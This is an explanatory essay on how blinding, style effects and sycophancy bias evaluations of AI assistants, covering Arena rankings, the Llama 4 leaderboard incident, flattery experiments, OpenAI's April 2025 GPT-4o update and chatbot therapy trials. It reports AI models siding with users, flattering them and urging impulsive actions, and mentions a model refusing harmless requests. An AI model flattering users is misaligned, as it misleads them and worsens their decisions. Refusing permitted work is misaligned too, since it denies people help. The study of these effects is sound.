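People's answers about which assistant they prefer are more credible when those answers have real consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann 2026), 1,500 people made economic choices, some after chatting with an unnamed AI. Those who had chatted then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and the researchers gave them an incentive to answer honestly. A version with extra flattery was slightly less popular than the ordinary one, though the difference was only marginally significant. The same method could measure how strongly people want to use one model again rather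 than another.

### Asking for the favourite first

None of these tests recorded which assistant each person preferred beforehand, so they can't show how many people would fail to pick their own favourite. Some cola tests do record this. Consumer NZ's *Pepsi beats Coke in blind taste test* (2024) reports that 9 of 11 staff members named Coca-Cola or one of its variants as their favourite, but Pepsi came top of nine brands in the blind tasting. Four of them mistook Pepsi for Coca-Cola. Eleven people are too few to settle anything about cola, but asking for their favourite before the tasting is the right order.

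No published test of general AI assistants seems to have used this design. The closest is the comparison by Feng and colleagues, in which physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its unnamed answers more strongly than other physicians did. Account holders don't necessarily prefer OpenEvidence, but the result suggests that at least some users' preferences persist when the name is hidden.

HUMAINE, a newer blind test described by VentureBeat, reports results for 22 groups defined by traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Across these groups, Google's Gemini 3 came first for trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the organisers also grouped people by the assistant they already use, they could show whether Gemini's support came mostly from its own users or also from people who use its rivals.

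In a YouGov survey from March to July 2026 that showed the assistants' names, reported in TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, Claude had the highest net satisfaction, 56.2, followed by Gemini with 46.5. In Karim's earlier blind test, people had chosen Gemini twice as often as Claude. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey asked current and former users about products they had picked for themselves, and the models had changed in the meantime. For the same reasons, comparing the results can't show how much of Claude's lead in the survey came from its name.

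A direct test would ask people to name their favourite assistant, have them compare it blind with a rival on their own prompts, and then repeat the comparison with the names showing. The difference between the two rounds would be the label's effect on how each person judges their favourite. Outsiders probably can't run this test on the GPT-4o that people protested about, because OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to it in February 2026 (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). Any two current assistants would work, as long as enough people feel strongly about one of them.

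## What can still mislead a rater who does not know the name?

Hiding an assistant's name removes the label effect but leaves the presentation effect, because an Arena voter still sees the answer's length, formatting, tone and flattery. Confident wording may also sway a voter who can't check the facts. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made a false claim about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in making volunteer voters look careless, and its own staff can be wrong too.

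Wu and Aji provide better evidence in *Style Over Substance*. They collected machine-written answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Adjusting the votes for style

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding style. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, the method LMSYS devised to check this.

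The ordinary Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for the visible differences between the two answers:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength gap + length weight × length gap + formatting weights × formatting gaps))**

The formatting gaps are differences in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each gap is relative, so the length gap is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 2%, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. LMSYS then rescales the gaps to make their weights comparable, and estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from the votes.

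| Feature | Weight | Worth in rating points, per unit of the rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 3 |

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 rating points, and A's answers are always one unit longer. Length explains 43 of those points. If the answers were equally long, A would lead by 27 points and win about 54% of votes. If A's answers were two units longer and it still won 60% of votes, length would explain 87 points, and B would be the stronger model after adjusting for length.

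The adjustment moved some real models a long way. Several models can share a rank because Arena treats close ratings as ties.

| Model | Rank before | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
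| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose only from fourth to third in a separate ranking on hard prompts.

The weights depend on which features are in the model. With formatting alone, lists had a weight of 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, because answers with lists also tend to be long and the list weight had included some of the effect of length. Similarly, the length weight may include the effect of quality that nobody measured. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer than a bare conclusion and often better. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised experiments in which researchers would vary length and formatting.

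Someone also has to decide what counts as style. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual votes and found that GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS mentions that words associated with refusal could be added to its model for controlling style. That would be a mistake in a ranking of usefulness, because a voter who is refused an answer to a harmless question is objecting to substance.

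Arena still corrects its ratings by adding terms to the formula. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of conversations with a single assistant into blind comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. On 12 May, Arena added a term to correct for each bias. The second bias appeared even though the comparisons hid the models' names. Voters may have preferred a style they had just got used to, or a model may continue more smoothly from text that a related model wrote.

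Extra terms can't help voters judge whether a claim is true, so in July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines votes with a check of factual accuracy. It is off by default, and readers have to find it in a "Corrections" menu (Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). Two weeks later, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models with programs based on millions of past votes (Arena's *Product Changelog*). Unless Arena corrects for voters' preference for long answers, these programs will probably favor them too.

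### A model tuned for voters

In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the site, by then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. Users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

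*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In Surge AI's example, someone asked the model what time it was and got bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of an answer.

With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The public version later came 32nd. Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models have nearly the same score, but style control clearly accounted for only a small part of it. The experimental version may have been better at conversation in ways that users would value, or voters may have liked things that style control did not count, such as emojis and enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes sentiment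 control, an extension that adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Sentiment control has the same weakness as style control, because good answers might also tend to sound more positive.

Meta had a partial defence, since the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and the model's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena's policy, published in September 2025, allows only generally available models on the leaderboard.

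Even if hiding the names had kept every voter from knowing that the model was Meta's, the ranking would still have misled anyone who relied on it to choose the public version.

### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, argues that the site's rules made this kind of tuning easier for some companies than for others. A handful of providers could test several private versions of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like, and one had tested 27. The critics had a stake. By their account, which Willison quotes, they began investigating after they submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that voters saw it less often than commercial models.

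Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. After 1,000 votes, the ratings of identical models still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such ratings would be about 22 points too high on average, a large error on a site where many models are nearly tied.

In its reply, Arena said that the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread they had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is plausible and the critics' figure is not.

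Arena also disputed several other claims:

- The critics put the share of open models at 8.8%, whereas Arena's statistics showed 40.9%. Arena said the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma.
- They reported a 112% gain from training on Arena data, but measured it on 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge, without any human votes.
- They accused Arena of favouring large companies. Arena replied that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, the company behind Aya Expanse, since January 2025.

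Arena accepted part of the criticism and promised to state openly that every provider may test several versions. If a company has tested more than ten at once, Arena will mark the published score as provisional until it receives 2,000 new votes.

New votes correct for luck but not for voters' taste. A company that tries 27 versions of a model with different styles will keep the one that voters like best. If they like it for its length and cheerfulness, its advantage will persist however many votes Arena collects. Arena's argument that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which a good benchmark should help people find, holds only if "better" means "preferred by voters".

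### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter its user excessively, is harder to measure than length or emoji use because it often lies in what the answer claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In every case the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

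They then ran three experiments on how this affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), it was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

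Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were when the AI took the participant's side.

| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
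| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Trust also rose by about half a point, so people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. There is also some evidence beyond their ratings, from messages that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

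The second experiment shows most clearly why blinding isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants rated the quality of replies credited to a person 0.64 points higher, and that of replies that took their side 0.90 points higher. Hiding the source would remove only the first difference. Although participants rated replies lower when told an AI had written them, the label made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their view of the dispute.

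Participants did not seem to notice the flattery, since Cheng and colleagues report that they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This may be because the flattering replies, besides praising them, mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, and a reader can't easily spot what an answer leaves out.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from people liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues say a baseline was hard to build because participants often took neutral replies as approval. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked a chatbot with extra flattery slightly less than the ordinary one. The two results are compatible if people dislike hearing that they are wrong but don't want more praise than an ordinary assistant already gives.

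The live chat also can't show that flattery made people's judgement worse. Nobody knew who was at fault in each conflict, and the critical chatbot was instructed to condemn the user whatever the story. Some participants who were talked out of an apology may not have owed one. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm because a large group of outsiders had judged the poster to be wrong, though they were mostly Reddit users with their own norms.

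### An update that tested well

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, it could see that the model was flattering users, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

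OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, including ones about behaviour, and the results generally looked good.
- It gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in ordinary use. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. These users seemed to like the update.
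- Its own expert testers talked to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Users approved but experts were uneasy, so the company had to choose between them and went with the users.

OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and testing it on their ratings makes the change look like an improvement. Testing with more users would not have helped, because they would have had the same preference.

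A label effect can't explain the approval, because the update had no new name and OpenAI did not announce it. The company's account doesn't give the size of the users' preference or the length of the test. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That diagnosis is reasonable, because users can give a thumbs-up seconds after an answer, before they see the consequences of an impulsive decision.

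The experts who sensed a problem did better than the users because they judged whether the model was behaving as OpenAI intended, while users rated whether they liked an answer. The experts were not blinded, but a blinded expert could have judged the same thing, so their success is not an argument against blind tests. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on such judgements even when the A/B test looks good, and it has promised to add tests for sycophancy.

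### Is a pleasing manner part of the help?

Even when blinding works perfectly, voters can report a benefit that comes partly from something other than the substance. They don't know who wrote the answers, and they respond to a real difference between them. Failed sham trials can produce a similar result, but there it happens because patients work out which group they are in and their beliefs distort the comparison.

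A patient who buys a drug after a trial with a broken blind may not get the benefit the trial reported, because some of it came from participants guessing which treatment they had, but someone who picks an assistant for its warm tone will get that tone every day. The four-part sum treats help and presentation as separate terms, but they are hard to tell apart for some requests, where the manner of the answer is much of what the person asked for. One of Surge AI's raters thought GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in her message and said it was like talking to a friend. Another wanted to vent and thought bullet points were the wrong way to respond.

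Raters may not separate beauty from usefulness at all. Karim found that a single underlying factor explained 63% of the variation in his participants' ratings of qualities such as clarity and prose, and that these two counted almost equally towards it. He concludes that people merge beauty and usefulness into one impression. But the same pattern would appear if the models that write clearly also write well, so it doesn't prove that raters confuse the two.

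The best argument for removing the effect of style from rankings is that style is easy to change. A developer can add headings and emojis without making any claim more accurate, and a user who likes lists can ask any assistant for them, but accuracy is much harder to get on request. If a ranking ignores this difference, buyers learn little from it about what they can't change themselves, and developers are encouraged to train models to produce padding.

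The argument against adjusting ratings for style is that the adjusted rating describes an assistant nobody can use, such as GPT-4o-mini with its style subtracted. If its long answers are long because they are thorough, the adjustment lowers its rating for being helpful. The weights are also averages over all kinds of request. Using a list gained a model a few points with Arena's voters but annoyed the rater who wanted to vent, and one weight can't be right for both. People don't always prefer longer answers either, and Karim's participants tended to pick shorter, more direct ones when asked to choose the most beautiful output. OpenAI similarly says in its first post that a single default tone can't suit 500 million weekly users.

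It makes sense to publish rankings both with and without adjustment for length and formatting. The raw ranking better predicts which assistant people will enjoy, and the adjusted one is better for comparing what the answers contain, provided readers remember that the adjustment also removes some real quality.

Flattery needs different treatment because it can change what people do. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave each verdict in both a friendly and a machine-like tone. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise, but the verdict had a large effect on both. Adjusting for positive wording could therefore penalise a kind, honest answer and would miss false reassurance in neutral prose.

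## What can be done when users cannot be blinded?

A trial that compares people who have a chatbot with people who have none can't blind its participants, because anyone who opens a chat window soon knows whether something answers. Researchers can hide only details such as the assistant's name and sometimes its version. The sham AIs in laboratory studies avoided this problem because they supposedly worked out of sight. People who get no chatbot are in the same position as untreated patients in medical trials.

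Researchers can partly compensate for the lack of blinding in several ways. One is to use an active control, a comparison activity that takes the same time and attention as the treatment but lacks the part thought to produce the benefit.

| Substitute | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Active control | Effects of time, attention and taking part in a study | People may hope for more from one activity than the other |
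| Weaker or scripted assistant behind the same screen | Effects of the name, the screen and having something to talk to | Users may notice the weakness, and the weaker version may itself help |
| Unannounced change of version | Effect of the announcement | Effects of length, tone and flattery; no comparison with having no assistant |
| Assessors who don't know the group | The assessors' own hopes | The participants' hopes and effort |
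| Expectations recorded in advance | Nothing directly, but researchers can check whether the groups started with equal hopes | Hopes that change after people learn their group |
| Outcome that doesn't depend on opinion | Flattering self-reports | Differences in effort, in choice of tasks and in whatever the measure misses |

In a briefing for a November 2025 meeting of outside advisers, FDA staff described a good control for a digital mental health treatment. People should use it for as long and as often as the treatment, find it as easy to use, and see similar content without the therapeutic part. The staff also listed an independent check of the blinding procedures before the main trial begins.

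### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used conversation about hobbies as an active control. Its 2,302 participants were broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem in that area. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot discussed the person's problem in eight groups and a hobby or interest in the ninth. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

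Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The hobby figure is high partly because that chatbot also gave advice, about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. The control group therefore still received advice, though not personal advice. Both figures are also self-reported, and some people may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

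The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and wellbeing into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). That is about a tenth of a standard deviation if the score is scaled in the usual way. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, and the interval included zero.

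Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but the reduction is relative to the hobby group, and they think talking about a hobby briefly lifted people's mood. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so the results can't show whether either kind was better than none. An active control allows only a narrower comparison, and in this trial discussing a problem with an AI did no more good than discussing a hobby with it.

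People who followed advice about a problem rated its benefit a full point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who did not follow it, and their wellbeing improved more. In the hobby group, which served as the control, the gap between those who followed the advice and those who did not was the same on the rating and slightly larger on wellbeing. Without that group, a company would probably have credited its advice about the problem for the difference. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are about.

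A comparison within the eight groups came closer to being blind. Everyone in these groups saw the same screen, but the chatbot had personal details and questionnaire answers for only half of them. A chatbot that mentions someone's circumstances may still reveal that it has this information. Access to the information raised the share who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and improved wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05. Even the personalised advice did no better than the hobby conversation.

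Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that more than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. This doesn't necessarily mean that people would follow any advice they were given. *Tailored to you* (2026), which builds on the trial, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

### Does a therapy chatbot's benefit shrink against a better control?

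If a therapy chatbot works mainly through attention and hope, its advantage should be largest over a waiting list, smaller over a book and smallest over another chatbot. Most of the chatbots in these trials offer cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits.

Reviews that sort the trials by type of control don't find this pattern. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports that chatbots reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations more than a waiting list did in three trials, and by 0.53 more than a book did in five. Two trials that compared chatbots with usual care found no significant advantage. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an advantage of 0.49 over passive controls and 0.60 over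 active ones, but the gap between the two could be due to chance. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that the first trial of the chatbot Woebot, in which the other students received only information, found an advantage of about 0.44 for depression and no significant one for anxiety.

These figures are only weak evidence that hope plays no part. The reviews compare small groups of different trials, with different chatbots and participants. A book is also a poor imitation of a conversation, and someone who volunteers to try a chatbot may be disappointed to get a book. People who get the less attractive option may also drop out. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, a pilot trial in Hong Kong, all 62 people assigned to the chatbot completed the questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 assigned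 to the hotline did.

The average effect is uncertain too. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an advantage of 0.46 over the controls, with an interval from 1.02 better to 0.10 worse. The review gives a p-value of 0.01, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.

Comparing several controls within one trial is more informative. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. The app users were asked to complete nine sessions, and the ChatGPT users to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them. The third group received the app afterwards, so it served as a waiting-list control.

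On a standard depression questionnaire, the app beat the waiting group by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT beat that group by 0.44. The app and ChatGPT differed by about a fifth of a point on a 27-point scale. The app's benefit therefore shrank almost to nothing when the control could also hold a conversation.

Ordinary ChatGPT may provide therapy nearly as well as the app, or both may have worked through hope and the routine of regular sessions. The trial can't separate these explanations, because ChatGPT gave real answers and so was not a sham. Participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, and neither chatbot produced a significant improvement on a second depression scale. The trial was also small. Kuta and colleagues based its minimum size on detecting a very large effect, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the app.

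### A scripted chatbot behind the same screen

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, blinded participants by giving everyone a chatbot. In October 2023, 160 adults began using a version of Woebot for two weeks. For 81 of them, an early OpenAI language model wrote some of the replies. The other 79 used the same app with a version that followed fixed rules. Only the source of the replies differed, so comparing the two versions isolates what the generative AI adds.

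At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group identified their version correctly. If everyone gave a guess, 66% of both groups thought they had generative AI, so the generative group's higher score doesn't show that they had found out. The blinding indexes are then +0.32 and −0.32. With groups this small, the true difference in belief could be up to about 15 percentage points either way.

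Users apparently expected the same from both versions, and they gave them almost the same satisfaction scores (23.5 and 24.0 out of 32) and the same score for how strong a bond they felt. Yet users said the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one. Either better understanding doesn't make people much more satisfied, or two weeks is too short for it to matter. The trial, which Woebot's maker ran, did not compare the versions' effects on depression, and both could have helped or done nothing.

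This blind would be harder to maintain now. In 2023, many people had little experience of fluent chatbots, and a scripted reply could pass for AI. Someone who has since used ChatGPT for years would probably recognise a script within a few messages. A more convincing control would be a current language model instructed to hold a friendly conversation without offering therapy, much like the hobby chatbot in the UK trial.

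### What the US regulator's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression. The agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the advisers supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) is milder, reporting that the committee "felt that waitlist controls may not be ideal".

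One adviser, Dr Torous, was concerned that many studies of digital tools had used waiting lists or inactive controls. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates such tools for health insurers and employers, agreed, and added that the tools help most when people are receiving no other care. A waiting list is therefore a reasonable comparison for a health plan whose members would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't show that the therapy in the software is what helps them.

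According to Mondaq, the idea of sham chatbots came from the agency's own speakers, who suggested double-blind, placebo-controlled trials because psychiatric patients respond so strongly to placebos. Neither summary records a demand for sham chatbots.

### Timing the work

METR's 2025 trial measured how long experienced developers took to complete tasks instead of relying on their opinions. The developers knew whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that they forecast AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated after the study that it had cut it by 20%. AI had increased their time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

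Unblinded trials are most convincing when the result goes against what the participants hoped for. For example, if participants worked harder with AI tools because they trusted them, the extra effort would have made AI look faster, so their trust can't easily explain a slowdown.

The 19% slowdown is now a dated figure. Even in 2025, METR worried that people would take it to mean that AI tools were generally useless, when its own research had shown AI completing tasks that take a person one to two hours. An earlier trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features instead cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The METR developers worked on projects they had known for an average of five years, so AI probably had less to add.

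METR began its second experiment in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards the data as a poor guide to the true effect, because the design had become difficult to run:

- Besides the growing reluctance to work without AI, a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some developers away.
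- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand.
- Some left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.
- Developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each had taken.

The second problem can hide some or all of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to two hours each, so the whole list takes 68 hours instead of 100, a saving of 32%. If she holds back two of those four from the study, the researchers see eight tasks that take 64 hours instead of 80, a saving of 20%. If she holds back all four, they measure no saving.

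Asking people about their expectations in advance helps here only if researchers also ask those who decline to take part. Otherwise they record only the participants' expectations, and in METR's case the participants were probably less enthusiastic than those who declined. *Evaluating Interactive AI* (Villa, Welsch and Denisova, 2024) describes a workshop on adding placebo controls to studies of AI users.

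METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, which might persuade reluctant developers to join. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, as Google did, so that developers can't leave any out, but those tasks may not resemble their own work. A third option is to have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. This prevents selection among tasks, but it would put off even more developers and need a larger sample.

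Timing also doesn't measure quality. Some developers in the second experiment wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Reviewers who don't know which condition produced the code could score these differences, if they can't recognise AI-written code from its style.

### Consent, sham chatbots and silent swaps

Researchers can hide which version someone has without telling them anything false. Before a blinded trial, they can explain that there are two versions, that one may lack the part under test, and that nobody will learn their version until the end. People who agree to this have not been tricked, and neither were the Houston knee patients.

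Other designs require deceiving participants. The students in the mouse experiment by von Felten and colleagues signed a consent form, but the form was partly meant to make the false story more credible, and they could not give informed consent to using an AI that didn't exist. The researchers explained the deception to everyone afterwards. That seems adequate when participants spent only an hour clicking, but it would be much less adequate if someone had spent a month confiding in a sham therapist.

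A sham chatbot might keep distressed people from seeking help that works. Researchers therefore need the same emergency safeguards in every arm, since crisis support isn't what they are testing. In the Woebot trial, both versions checked what users typed for signs that they might harm themselves or others, and offered helplines. Campellone and colleagues also excluded anyone with a current suicide plan or a recent attempt. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI model to check every reply before participants saw it. It blocked 0.09% of replies for potentially harmful advice that would otherwise have reached 22 people.

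Because of these precautions, the trials that researchers can ethically run with a sham provide the least evidence about the people at greatest risk. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that their findings from one short conversation may not apply to vulnerable people over long periods. For severe depression, a better trial gives everyone an established treatment and adds the chatbot for one group.

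Waiting lists raise ethical problems too. Kuta and colleagues asked the waiting group not to use any chatbot for psychological help for three weeks, after which they received the app. That is a small sacrifice for people who were not in treatment, but it would be a larger one for someone who depends on a chatbot.

Companies can also run unannounced tests on their customers, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. One defence of this practice is that companies change their models all the time, and a random comparison exposes fewer people to a bad version than a release to everybody. But a bad version can still harm the people who try it, and they usually don't know they are taking part in a test.

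General consent in advance would solve most of this. A company could ask users whether it may sometimes change the model without notice, let them withdraw at any time, and tell them afterwards what it changed. It could exclude conversations in which someone is in distress, as well as people who use the assistant as a companion. The protest over GPT-4o showed how much a change can hurt these users, and they would probably notice the change anyway.

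### A complete design for one assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to adults who are retaking school mathematics, and says that students improve because the tutor responds to their own mistakes. Researchers recruit volunteers and ask them all, including those who then decline, how many marks they expect to gain with and without the tutor. They randomly assign those who agree to one of five arms for six weeks:

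- **Waiting:** no tutor until after the final exam.
- **Lessons:** recorded lessons and exercises, for as many hours a week as the tutor groups spend.
- **Scripted tutor:** the tutor's name, screen and friendly tone, with prepared explanations that ignore the student's own mistakes. Students know only that they have one of two versions.
- **Real tutor, unannounced:** the full product, with the same information about two versions.
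- **Real tutor, announced:** the full product, with a truthful statement that it is the full product.

There are two outcomes. Students rate their own understanding out of 100, and examiners who don't know the arms mark a test out of 100. The average gains in this invented trial are:

| Arm | Gain in self-rated understanding | Gain in exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 6 | 5 |
| Lessons | 12 | 9 |
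| Scripted tutor | 18 | 10 |
| Real tutor, unannounced | 21 | 14 |
| Real tutor, announced | 25 | 14 |

Each subtraction estimates something different:

| Subtraction | What it estimates | Self-rating | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons − waiting | Regular study time, attention and the content of the lessons | 6 | 4 |
| Scripted tutor − lessons | A chat with a friendly tutor instead of a recording | 6 | 1 |
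| Unannounced real tutor − scripted tutor | Responding to the student's own mistakes, if the blind holds | 3 | 4 |
| Announced − unannounced real tutor | Being told that it is the full product | 4 | 0 |
| Announced real tutor − waiting | Everything together, as in an ordinary unblinded trial | 19 | 9 |

The company could truthfully advertise a lead of 9 marks over students who waited, but only 4 of those marks come from the feature it credits. The 19-point lead in self-ratings is even more misleading, because most of it comes from study time, a friendly chat and the announcement.

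The third subtraction depends on the blind, so at the end of the first week the researchers ask students which version they think they have. Suppose 70% of the unannounced group and 40% of the scripted group answer "the full one". If everyone in the announced group believes the announcement, belief is 30 percentage points higher there than in the unannounced group, and self-ratings are 4 points higher. Belief is 30 percentage points lower in the scripted group than in the unannounced group, so belief alone could explain the whole 3-point difference between those two groups' self-ratings. The announcement did not raise exam marks, so the 4-mark difference between the same two groups is more credible. This check assumes that belief affects users of both versions equally, which may not be true.

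If individual gains vary with a standard deviation of 15 marks, the trial would need about 220 students per arm, or 1,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-mark difference. Even then, each difference between arms would be uncertain by almost 3 marks either way, so the scripted tutor's 1-mark advantage over the lessons could easily be due to chance.

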